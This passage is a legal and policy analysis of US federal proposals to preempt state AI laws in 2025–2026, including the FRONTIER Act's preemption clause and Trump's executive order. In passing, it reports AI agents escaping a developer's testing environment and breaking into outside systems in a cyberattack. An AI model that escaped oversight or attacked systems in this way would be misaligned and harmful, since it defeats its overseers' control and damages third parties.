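Scalise released no text and announced no concessions to Democrats. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense. He also noted that Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson had done little to promote it. On 26 November, Representative Matsui's office (2025) published a letter from House members to the leaders of both parties, opposing any moratorium in the defense bill. The 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress that month also opposed it.

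In early December, congressional leaders left preemption out of the final defense bill. Scalise said they would look for another bill to attach it to. On 11 December, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. The order let the administration act without waiting for Congress, but it could not override state laws as a statute can.

### Blackburn's draft and the White House offer

In March 2026 the White House set out what it wanted from Congress, including a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, published her own draft bill the same month. MultiState calls it the first legislative text for a federal AI framework that Congress could consider. The draft covered consumer safety, protections for children, online platform liability and intellectual property.

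Blackburn had always said that protections should come before preemption, which helps explain her change of role. Her draft coupled preemption with far more protections than Cruz had been willing to accept. The draft's breadth was also a weakness, because each subject it covered had its own opponents. Platform liability alone has divided Congress for years. MultiState expected the draft to face significant political hurdles in both chambers.

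In June, the administration similarly offered to back bills on child safety and digital replicas in exchange for preemption, but the offer produced no agreement. Both attempts combined preemption with protections for children and artists, while the main House proposal of 2026 combined it with safety rules for AI companies.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as a real compromise that everyone hates. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted substantial federal regulation, while Trahan, who had pushed for stricter oversight of AI, accepted a three-year ban on state rules about how companies develop models.

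The draft offered far more in return for that ban than any earlier proposal had. Large developers that broke its transparency and audit rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. The draft also protected whistleblowers and authorized $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license the auditors. The center's authority and the ban on state laws would both have ended after three years. Congress would then have had to renew the federal rules or let the states regulate again.

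Some of the fiercest criticism came from groups that want strong federal AI rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had begun running ads in Trahan's state against her position before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI also opposed passing the draft as written, but said a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

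Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers were also alarmed and that 203 of them signed a letter against the proposed preemption.

The draft also differed from what the industry had asked for. NetChoice, the trade association that had backed the 2025 moratorium, supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and said sharing data with auditors could expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) pointed out that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. A bill with enough regulation to attract Democrats could therefore lose the president's support.

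Five days after the draft's release, Trahan said that she was willing to change it and that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It kept the June draft's provisions on the most advanced models but dropped the broad ban on state rules about AI development. States would lose power over only three subjects: audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk.

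The sponsors gave different reasons for accepting the bargain in statements published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first draft so that its authors could develop a better bill, and that this had worked. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the new bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass this Congress and get the president's signature. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted companies to have to disclose events like one that same week, when an AI system escaped its developer's testing environment. She was apparently referring to the OpenAI incident that California later sued over.

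Narrower preemption won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill, and on 28 July Trahan's office quoted nine organizations in favor. Broadband Breakfast noted that they did not include CCIA, the technology trade group that had valued preemption at $600 billion. Its absence suggests that the bill no longer offered the kind of preemption the group had campaigned for, though it does not necessarily mean that CCIA opposed the bill.

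In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed overriding state safeguards and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included protections for whistleblowers, but the sponsors removed them while narrowing the bill's override of state laws.

### The Senate talks

The Senate worked on a separate bill that would have regulated frontier developers more strictly. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess but canceled it to focus on child safety, Stan reported. By September, AI agents had broken into outside systems, researchers leaving the leading companies had issued public warnings, and members of both parties were asking for more oversight.

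Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the terms for Reuters on 11 September, relying on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a bill with three main elements:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
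- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as the risk that someone uses one to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

A duty of care often matters only after an accident, when a court asks whether the company took enough precautions. The negotiators were considering enforcing it earlier by letting the commerce secretary ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

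This offer was a major shift for supporters of preemption. In 2025 Cruz had wanted to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules, but fourteen months later he was negotiating over a federal power to keep products off the market.

The talks lost momentum in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

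The main public dispute was over who should test the models, and for what. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help people develop biological or nuclear weapons. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats when he described the bill. He left out cyberattacks, which was a large omission because AI agents had carried one out that summer.

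Rozen reported that the House planned to sit for only one week before the 3 November election and the Senate for three. A bill with no published text would have had to get through committee and both chambers in that time.

Cantwell had been the leading Senate opponent of the 2025 moratorium. The new bill would also have overridden state laws, though far fewer of them, yet her public complaint in September was about testing. She may have objected to the preemption in private, but her statement suggests that some Democrats who had rejected preemption outright were prepared to discuss it if the federal rules were strong enough.

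### From October to early December 2026

In October, Cantwell published her own framework for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal revived the three-senator talks. No text from those talks appears to have become public by early December, and no committee appears to have voted on a preemption bill.

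The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January, so they had less reason to accept the terms from the summer. On 19 November, Trahan released her plan to turn the FRONTIER Act's ban into a federal floor, but not the full text of the new version.

Obernolte's office had promoted the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws, but a federal floor would not provide that uniformity. He would have to accept a very different bargain, or Trahan would need to find other Republicans. H.R. 9925 will also expire and have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress takes office in the first days of January 2027. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) treated preemption as a question for the next Congress and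 mentioned no attempt to put it in the year-end defense bill.

Senate Democrats spent November discussing what to do with their new majority. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the party in the Senate, asking for a "day-one plan" that would support outside evaluation of AI models and hold companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI and raised the idea of banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors on their own. The letter does not mention state laws, even though Colorado's AI Act had been one of the main targets of preemption.

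Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of the leading companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that he preferred a joint committee of both chambers. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set guardrails quickly.

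### What supporters offered, and who refused

State officials have opposed every broad version of preemption, whatever Congress offered with it. Most of the legislators who signed the 2026 letter had not signed the one in 2025. State officials' main complaint is that they would lose the power to respond to new problems, and better federal rules do little to address that. Some, such as Doug Fiefia of Utah, would still leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

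Safety and consumer groups have been more willing to bargain. They rejected the moratorium, split over the June draft and were friendlier to the FRONTIER Act. Their responses roughly match Steinhauser's principle that Congress should protect as much as it preempts. But the sponsors won Public Knowledge's support by taking away fewer state powers rather than by adding federal duties, so the scope of preemption seems to matter to these groups at least as much as what Congress offers in return.

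The companies and the White House were at first the main supporters of preemption, and each concession gives them less of what they wanted. NetChoice backed a moratorium with no new federal duties and objected to audits. A developer that already complies with California's law might prefer a few similar state laws to one federal agency that can stop it from releasing a model. That would explain why the industry has been less enthusiastic about the offers with the most concessions than it was about the moratorium, although companies have made too few public statements to be sure.

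Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which shows that some compromise is possible. But the bill has never come to a vote, and six sponsors in a House of 435 are weak evidence that a majority would support it.

The kinds of bills supporters have used to pursue preemption have made agreement harder. In 2025, they attached it to bills that Congress was almost certain to pass, which let them skip the slow work of writing federal AI rules. But when preemption threatened to delay one of these bills, leaders could drop it and pass the rest. The 2026 proposals were mostly separate bills that included substantive federal rules, and Congress ran out of time to pass them.

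Democrats will still need Republican votes for a bill of their own. Hickenlooper expects the party to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Republicans can therefore keep asking for preemption in exchange for federal safety rules, and Democrats can refuse that trade while the state laws remain in force.

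## How far a preemption clause reaches

The main federal proposals since 2025 would displace very different amounts of state law. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law written specifically for AI. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act covered state laws on how developers build models. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, covers three subjects related mainly to catastrophic risk. But its ban on state rules has no end date, and one ambiguous word in it could determine whether California's frontier law survives.

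### Five things to check

A preemption clause may take up only a few lines of a long bill. To work out what it would do to a particular state law, a reader has to check five things:

1. The subject. What does a state law have to be about, and how directly, before the clause applies?
2. The persons protected. Does the clause shield every company from state rules, or only some, such as developers?
3. The state acts forbidden. Does it stop states from passing new laws, enforcing old ones, or both?
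4. The savings clause. Which laws stay in force even though they deal with the subject?
5. The dates. When does the ban start, and does it expire?

The reach of a preemption clause depends heavily on the phrase that links state laws to its subject. Bullock compares three such phrases. A clause covering laws "relating to" AI would displace any state law that referred to AI or had a connection with it. The federal law on junk email uses the much narrower phrase "expressly regulates", which judges can largely apply by reading the state law's text. The June draft uses "specifically regulating", which falls between the two in breadth and appears in no existing federal preemption law.

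Bullock expects judges to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In the slaughterhouse case, California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses. Otherwise a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on selling their meat. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption of a rule on training AI models by addressing it to the companies that sell the models.

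### The 2025 moratorium

The ten-year moratorium covered the broadest subject matter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it applied to state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Companies that use AI would have benefited as well as those that develop it. For example, an employer that screened job applicants with AI would have been exempt from state rules on the practice.

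The ban applied to enforcement, so existing state laws would have stayed on the books without effect. Its savings clause exempted generally applicable laws and laws that made AI easier to develop or use. A state could still have prosecuted someone for committing fraud with a cloned voice, but it could not have enforced a law that required chatbots to identify themselves.

The later five-year compromise made its exemptions depend on how heavily a state law burdened AI. The White House proposed a similar test in March 2026, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", Biometric Update reported.

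A burden test makes it very hard to predict which laws will survive. A developer could argue that California's frontier law, SB 53, costs too much to follow, and California could reply that large companies can easily afford to publish a safety framework. Neither side would know whether the law survived until a court weighed the costs, and every other law that a company challenged would need the same review.

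### The June 2026 draft

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it met the safety thresholds for release. The ban would not have applied to general laws or to rules on activities after deployment. It would have lasted three years, as would the federal audit and transparency duties.

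Even the draft's supporters and neutral readers disagreed about which laws it would displace. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, and part of SB 942, the state's watermarking law. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave the Illinois law in place. That seems wrong, because the Illinois law regulates how developers assess models before release, which the draft included in its definition of development.

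Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced more than Trahan's office listed, including Colorado's revised law on automated decisions and parts of the Texas AI act. For example, Texas forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Few people would object to that ban, but it is a rule about development. Texas could still have prosecuted people under its general criminal laws.

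He may be too confident about Colorado. The revised law relies mainly on notices that a bank or employer gives consumers after it has put a system to use, so the draft's exception for activities after deployment should have protected at least that part. Any duties on the developer before release would have been much more likely to be preempted.

Chatbot laws are harder to classify. DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots to remain unaffected, while Bullock considered the outcome uncertain. Both views are reasonable, because one chatbot law can contain several kinds of rules. California's SB 243 requires reminders for children, which a company can add to its app without changing the model. But if retraining the model is the only reliable way to prevent sexually explicit output, a rule against such output may count as regulating model development.

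Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposed the draft, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That was accurate for frontier safety, where federal rules would have replaced state ones, but the draft would also have removed California's training data disclosure rule with no federal equivalent.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

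Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the narrower clause that the sponsors wrote after the criticism of the June draft. It forbids states and local governments to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- Risk disclosure. This covers what a developer tells a state or the public about how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them, and which features of a model bear on them.
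- Outside audits. This covers any check of a developer's catastrophic-risk practices by someone else, including state certification or approval as a condition of training or releasing a model.
- Incident reporting. This covers reports to a government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

This clause does not preempt AB 2013. The training data summaries that California requires help authors and privacy advocates, but they are not required to manage catastrophic risk. Colorado's law and the Texas ban on developing AI for criminal purposes also fall outside the three areas.

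The savings clause exempts general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing. California could therefore continue its lawsuit against OpenAI. But if SB 53 were preempted, the state could no longer base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of it. A state might recover some of its lost power through the purchasing exemption, by refusing to buy AI from any developer that had not passed an outside audit.

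The exception for minors gives states more power than the one for use and deployment. States can regulate the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, testing or release. The bill attaches no such condition to rules that protect minors from harmful uses of AI, so a state could probably require a developer to retrain a chatbot that encouraged children to hurt themselves.

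#### What counts as a new obligation

The effect of section 9 could depend on the word "new". If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, California's SB 53 would already have been in force for 14 months, so its duties would not be new in the ordinary sense. On that reading, the bill would let California, New York and Illinois keep their frontier laws and would stop only later additions.

The sponsors plainly wanted the clause to reach some existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives those three laws as examples. A court could reach that result by reading "new" as meaning additional to what federal law and general state law require. The clause also bans states from enforcing such rules, not just adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors had existing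 laws in mind.

But a state could reasonably reply that the June draft expressly barred states from keeping existing laws in effect, and that the sponsors dropped that wording when they rewrote the clause. The ban on enforcement would still have a use if section 9 covers only future laws, because it would stop a state from enforcing a law it adopted in violation of that section. Courts also give more weight to a statute's text than to a summary from one sponsor's office.

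If "new" means additional to federal duties, a state rule that repeats a federal duty might not count as new. California could then keep the parts of SB 53 that match the federal law and seek its own penalties, much as states can enforce duties that match the federal rules on medical devices. Companies would still have one set of duties, but more than one government could enforce it.

The sponsors' reading is probably more likely to win, because a law that left the three existing frontier laws untouched would do little to create a uniform standard. But the states' argument is strong enough that California would have good reason to test it in court. Congress could avoid that lawsuit by deleting "new" or listing the laws it means to displace.

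#### Smaller developers

The FRONTIER Act puts its federal duties on frontier developers, but section 9 protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless they only deploy it. This seems to create a gap. A company that trained a specialized model for designing viruses with far less computing power than the federal threshold would have no duties under the Act. Section 9 might also stop a state from requiring the company to have the model checked.

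The bill's definitions make this gap smaller than it looks. They define a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier developer's frontier model, and Section 9 uses that term to limit both the disclosure and audit areas. A state could therefore argue that a small company's virus model, however dangerous, cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, and that the state remains free to require disclosures and audits.

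This would let states impose heavier disclosure rules on small developers than on the largest ones, an odd result that a judge might decide Congress could not have intended. The sponsors do not explain why they protected all developers. One likely reason was to stop states from applying frontier-style rules to startups, which the federal bill deliberately spares.

Any gap would probably grow over time. The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the federal duties might not cover those models, and only Congress could change that.

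#### Safety and security incidents

The incident-reporting area has the weakest limits. Its clause on "safety or security incidents" covers any AI model and is not limited to catastrophic risk. One of its examples is a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which could include both a failure that lets someone steal a frontier model and a failed filter that lets a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose.

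Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in July that drafting problems might extend preemption to laws on safety issues that AI creates for patients and consumers. The warning applies best to this clause. If a state required developers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients, a developer could argue that section 9 bars the requirement because the reports concern safety incidents. The state could probably still require hospitals to report the same errors, because a hospital that only uses the software is not a developer.

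The state would point to the clause's heading, which refers to "Frontier AI", and its later reference to "other events" that could lead to catastrophic harm as signs that the whole area concerns catastrophes. The developer would answer that the drafters limited the disclosure and audit areas to catastrophic risk, while the clause on safety incidents lists catastrophic harm as only one of several examples. Judges often treat such a difference as deliberate.

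The problem could affect an existing law, California's SB 243, which will require chatbot operators to report referrals to crisis services. The exception for minors should protect the reports on children. For adults, an operator that trains its own model might claim that the reports concern safety incidents. This claim seems weak, since a referral may mean the safeguard worked, but limiting the whole clause to catastrophic risk would rule the claim out.

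#### Stricter rules on the same risks

Section 9 covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are among the lighter ways to regulate a dangerous model. It does not mention a duty to test a model in-house or to take reasonable care, or liability for a catastrophe. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring developers to publish their test results but not from requiring them to run the tests.

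Developers would have two arguments against such a law, though neither is sure to succeed. The federal bill lets each company identify its own risk thresholds, and a court might find that a state rule obstructs that choice, as the Supreme Court did with airbags in *Geier*. The savings clause's limit on state rules about training and release also suggests that Congress wanted to keep states out of those subjects.

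State whistleblower protections would probably survive as well, because a ban on punishing employees who report dangers does not require the developer to disclose anything, undergo an audit or report an incident. This matters because the bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

Like section 9, section 5 of the bill would displace state law. It gives licensed auditors immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Injured people could sue only in federal court, and only over death or serious injury that the auditor caused through willful misconduct. The threat of losing a license would have to provide most of the deterrence against careless audits that negligence suits might otherwise provide.

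### Four state laws under three proposals

The table applies each text to SB 53, AB 2013, Colorado's revised law on automated decisions, and the rules for minors in SB 243. The moratorium column uses the ten-year version.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier safety) | Displaced: it regulates AI models directly | Displaced: it covers safety decisions that developers make before release | Unclear, probably displaced: it covers risk disclosure and incident reports, but its duties may not be "new" |
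| AB 2013 (training data) | Displaced: it regulates developers of AI systems | Displaced, according to both Trahan's office and Bullock | Kept: its disclosures do not concern catastrophic risk |
| Colorado (automated decisions) | Displaced: it regulates automated decision systems | Unclear: notices to consumers come after deployment, but duties on developers may not | Kept: it falls outside all three areas |
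| SB 243 (chatbots and minors) | Displaced: it regulates AI systems and has no exemption | Unclear: reminders come after deployment, but limits on content may require retraining | Kept: the bill exempts laws that protect minors |

The five-year version of the moratorium would make it unclear whether SB 243 is preempted, because a court would have to decide whether the law placed too heavy a burden on AI. The White House's "undue burdens" test would leave the status of SB 53, AB 2013 and Colorado's law equally uncertain.

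### When state rules end and federal rules begin

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sets no start date for section 9, so the ban on state rules would begin when the bill became law. Most of the federal duties would begin later. They also depend on a developer's size:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
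- A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

The last column assumes that Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027.

| Provision | Whom it binds | When it starts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state rules | States and local governments | On enactment | 1 March 2027 |
| Emergency orders | All frontier developers | On enactment | 1 March 2027 |
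| Public report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers | On enactment | 1 March 2027 |
| Incident reports to the Commerce Department | All frontier developers | Once the department sets up a reporting system, due within 180 days | By 28 August 2027 |
| Safety framework, yearly compliance audit and registration | Large frontier developers | Within a year of enactment | By 1 March 2028 |
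| Assessments by a licensed organization | Very large frontier developers | Within a year of the first license | By 28 August 2028, if licensing takes 180 days |

If section 9 does reach SB 53, then starting in March 2027 California could no longer require safety frameworks, and no federal law would require them for another year. Developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online, since the leading developers published theirs before any law required it. But they could weaken those frameworks without having to explain why.

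Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about audits, saying that the market for outside assessments would take years to set up, while preemption would take effect immediately. This concern is fair for the licensed organizations, which do not exist yet, but it applies less to the yearly compliance audit, whose auditor needs no license. On the timetable above, the federal compliance audit would begin only two months after the Illinois audit requirement, which starts on 1 January 2028.

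Congress could close the gap by letting each state rule continue until the matching federal duty begins. That would leave companies with two sets of rules for up to 18 months, which seems a small burden given how similar the rules are.

#### Whether the ban would expire

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no sunset, so its ban on state rules would last until Congress repealed or changed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this would permanently restrict the states. The June draft's three-year limit would have forced Congress to review the arrangement, though Congress could have renewed it. A sunset would also have ended the federal duties, so a permanent law avoids the risk that both federal and state protections lapse because Congress cannot agree on a renewal.

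Utah state representative Doug Fiefia was still objecting in December 2026 to a three-year preemption provision in the pending frontier bill. He may have been thinking of the June draft, which had a three-year term, or Trahan may have added a limit to her updated bill. The full text of that bill was not yet available when Targeted News Service carried her announcement in November.

### What the bill offers in return

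In some respects the federal rules would be stronger than the state rules they replace. California accepts whatever safety framework a developer writes, but the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements and review them every year. A developer would also have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would have covered the OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 if the agents ran on a frontier model, whereas the state laws may not have required a report.

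The largest developers would also face a check that no state requires. At least every six months, a licensed organization would assess whether a company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can measure either precisely, so the result would depend heavily on the assessor's judgment.

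The developer has 14 days after receiving the assessment to describe how it will fix any weaknesses. The assessor then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. A developer that refuses access, fails to file its reports or misrepresents the facts can owe up to $1 million a day in penalties. But the bill sets no penalty for leaving a weakness unfixed. Bullock criticized the June draft for the same omission.

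Unless the danger is imminent, the developer can release a model that its assessor considers inadequately protected. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this leaves the decision with companies that have a strong incentive to release risky systems. The company would still face pressure from the assessor's findings, since it has to publish a summary and a redacted report.

#### State attorneys general

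State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and assessments, and could then sue over violations of the federal rules. They would normally have to notify the federal government before suing. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while that case was pending. If the federal suit came later, the state's case would be paused.

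This arrangement helps most when the federal government does nothing and less when it acts weakly, because a state can resume its case only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement that a court made binding might therefore end the state's case too.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office called the June version of shared enforcement "cooperative federalism" and compared it to the federal laws on children's privacy and clean air. The children's privacy law is the closer comparison because states would enforce a federal standard and could not set a stricter one on the three subjects section 9 covers.

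#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary's power to act against an imminent catastrophic risk covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The process has several stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
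3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, even if a hearing is still pending. It ends sooner if the secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings, or if seven days have passed since the secretary's decision on a hearing.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but only after finding that the danger still exists.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Before an order is final, courts can hear only constitutional claims. Anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, in most cases, later models that the developer trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

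The same section would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. Bullock criticized the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 for giving the company no due process. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a hearing if the government had based the controls on such a risk.

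#### The sponsors' case and the updated bill

The sponsors argue that a national product needs national protections. When they released the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", in an article quoted by DLA Piper. Obernolte also told Ripon Advance that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road". The federal duties and the emergency power support the argument for national protections well. The claim about clear rules is weaker while companies cannot tell from the text whether SB 53 would still bind them.

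Trahan's plan to turn section 9 into a federal floor would make the meaning of "new" matter less and would let California keep requiring safety frameworks during the first year, when there would be no federal requirement to compare them with.

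## What the president, federal agencies and courts can do without Congress

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to hold back state AI laws until Congress passes a national standard. The order could not override any state law by itself, and agencies missed most of its deadlines. In its first year, courts paused two state AI laws that the Justice Department had criticized, but Elon Musk's xAI had started both cases, and neither court struck a law down. The order was more effective as a threat, as when Louisiana legislators withdrew three AI bills after hearing that the state could lose federal broadband money.

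### What the order told each agency to do

A president can direct how federal agencies use the powers they already have. A presidential order can bind states or private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to issue it. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized him to do so.

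Trump's order mostly stays within this limit. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, does not declare any state law void. It directs officials to sue states, list objectionable state laws, attach conditions to grants and draft a bill for Congress, all "consistent with applicable law".

| Section | Task | Deadline | Progress by December 2026 |
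|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department joined one xAI lawsuit and filed a brief in another |
| 4 | Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no list appears to have followed |
| 5(a) | Commerce bars the listed states from leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed; states were still waiting for guidance in late September |
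| 5(b) | Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | None | No sign by June that the White House had withheld money |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due without the list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its statute overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; the commission proposed a statement in July |
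| 8 | White House advisers draft a preemption proposal for Congress | None | Released in March 2026 |

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws matters most because two other parts of the order depend on it. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The order does not define "onerous", so the department could also list almost any law it considers a heavy burden.

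By late April the department was more than a month late, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the broadband program, also had trouble with the definition, and its chief of staff said in February that officials were trying to narrow it.

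The order threatens only part of the $42 billion BEAD broadband program, the "non-deployment funds" left over after states pay for building networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, NTIA expected $21 billion to remain after it approved every construction plan in August. That is an average of $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program, though actual shares vary widely.

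In September NTIA set aside some of the money for homes and businesses that still lacked service. It said it would not issue more guidance right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). That guidance must specify which states lose access to funding because of their AI laws. States were still waiting for it on 30 September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

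#### Whether the government could withhold the money

Congress often attaches conditions to federal money, within limits set by the Supreme Court. A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, and it must relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because young drinkers make the roads more dangerous. In 2012 it held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, because that money was over a tenth of a typical state's budget and states had no real choice but to accept the conditions.

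A more basic problem with the broadband condition is that Congress never set it. The 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws, so NTIA would need to find authority for the condition in its general powers over the program. In a March letter, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) called any attempt to withhold the money over AI laws "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend what Congress has appropriated.

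The order seems written with these objections in mind. The condition applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may mean that it does not apply at all. The order also requires NTIA to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. That explanation would help to show that the condition relates to the grant, but the connection is thin, because a law on how insurers use AI, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable.

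States would probably win a case arguing that the funding condition was unclear and that the administration lacked the authority to impose it. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the administration from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement in return for transportation grants, a condition that Congress also had not written. An argument that the condition is coercive would be weaker, because leftover broadband money is a small part of any state's budget.

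The delay makes the threat harder to challenge in court, because a state will struggle to show that it has lost anything until the Commerce Department names it. Meanwhile, its legislators have to guess which bills might cost it the money.

### The FCC and the FTC

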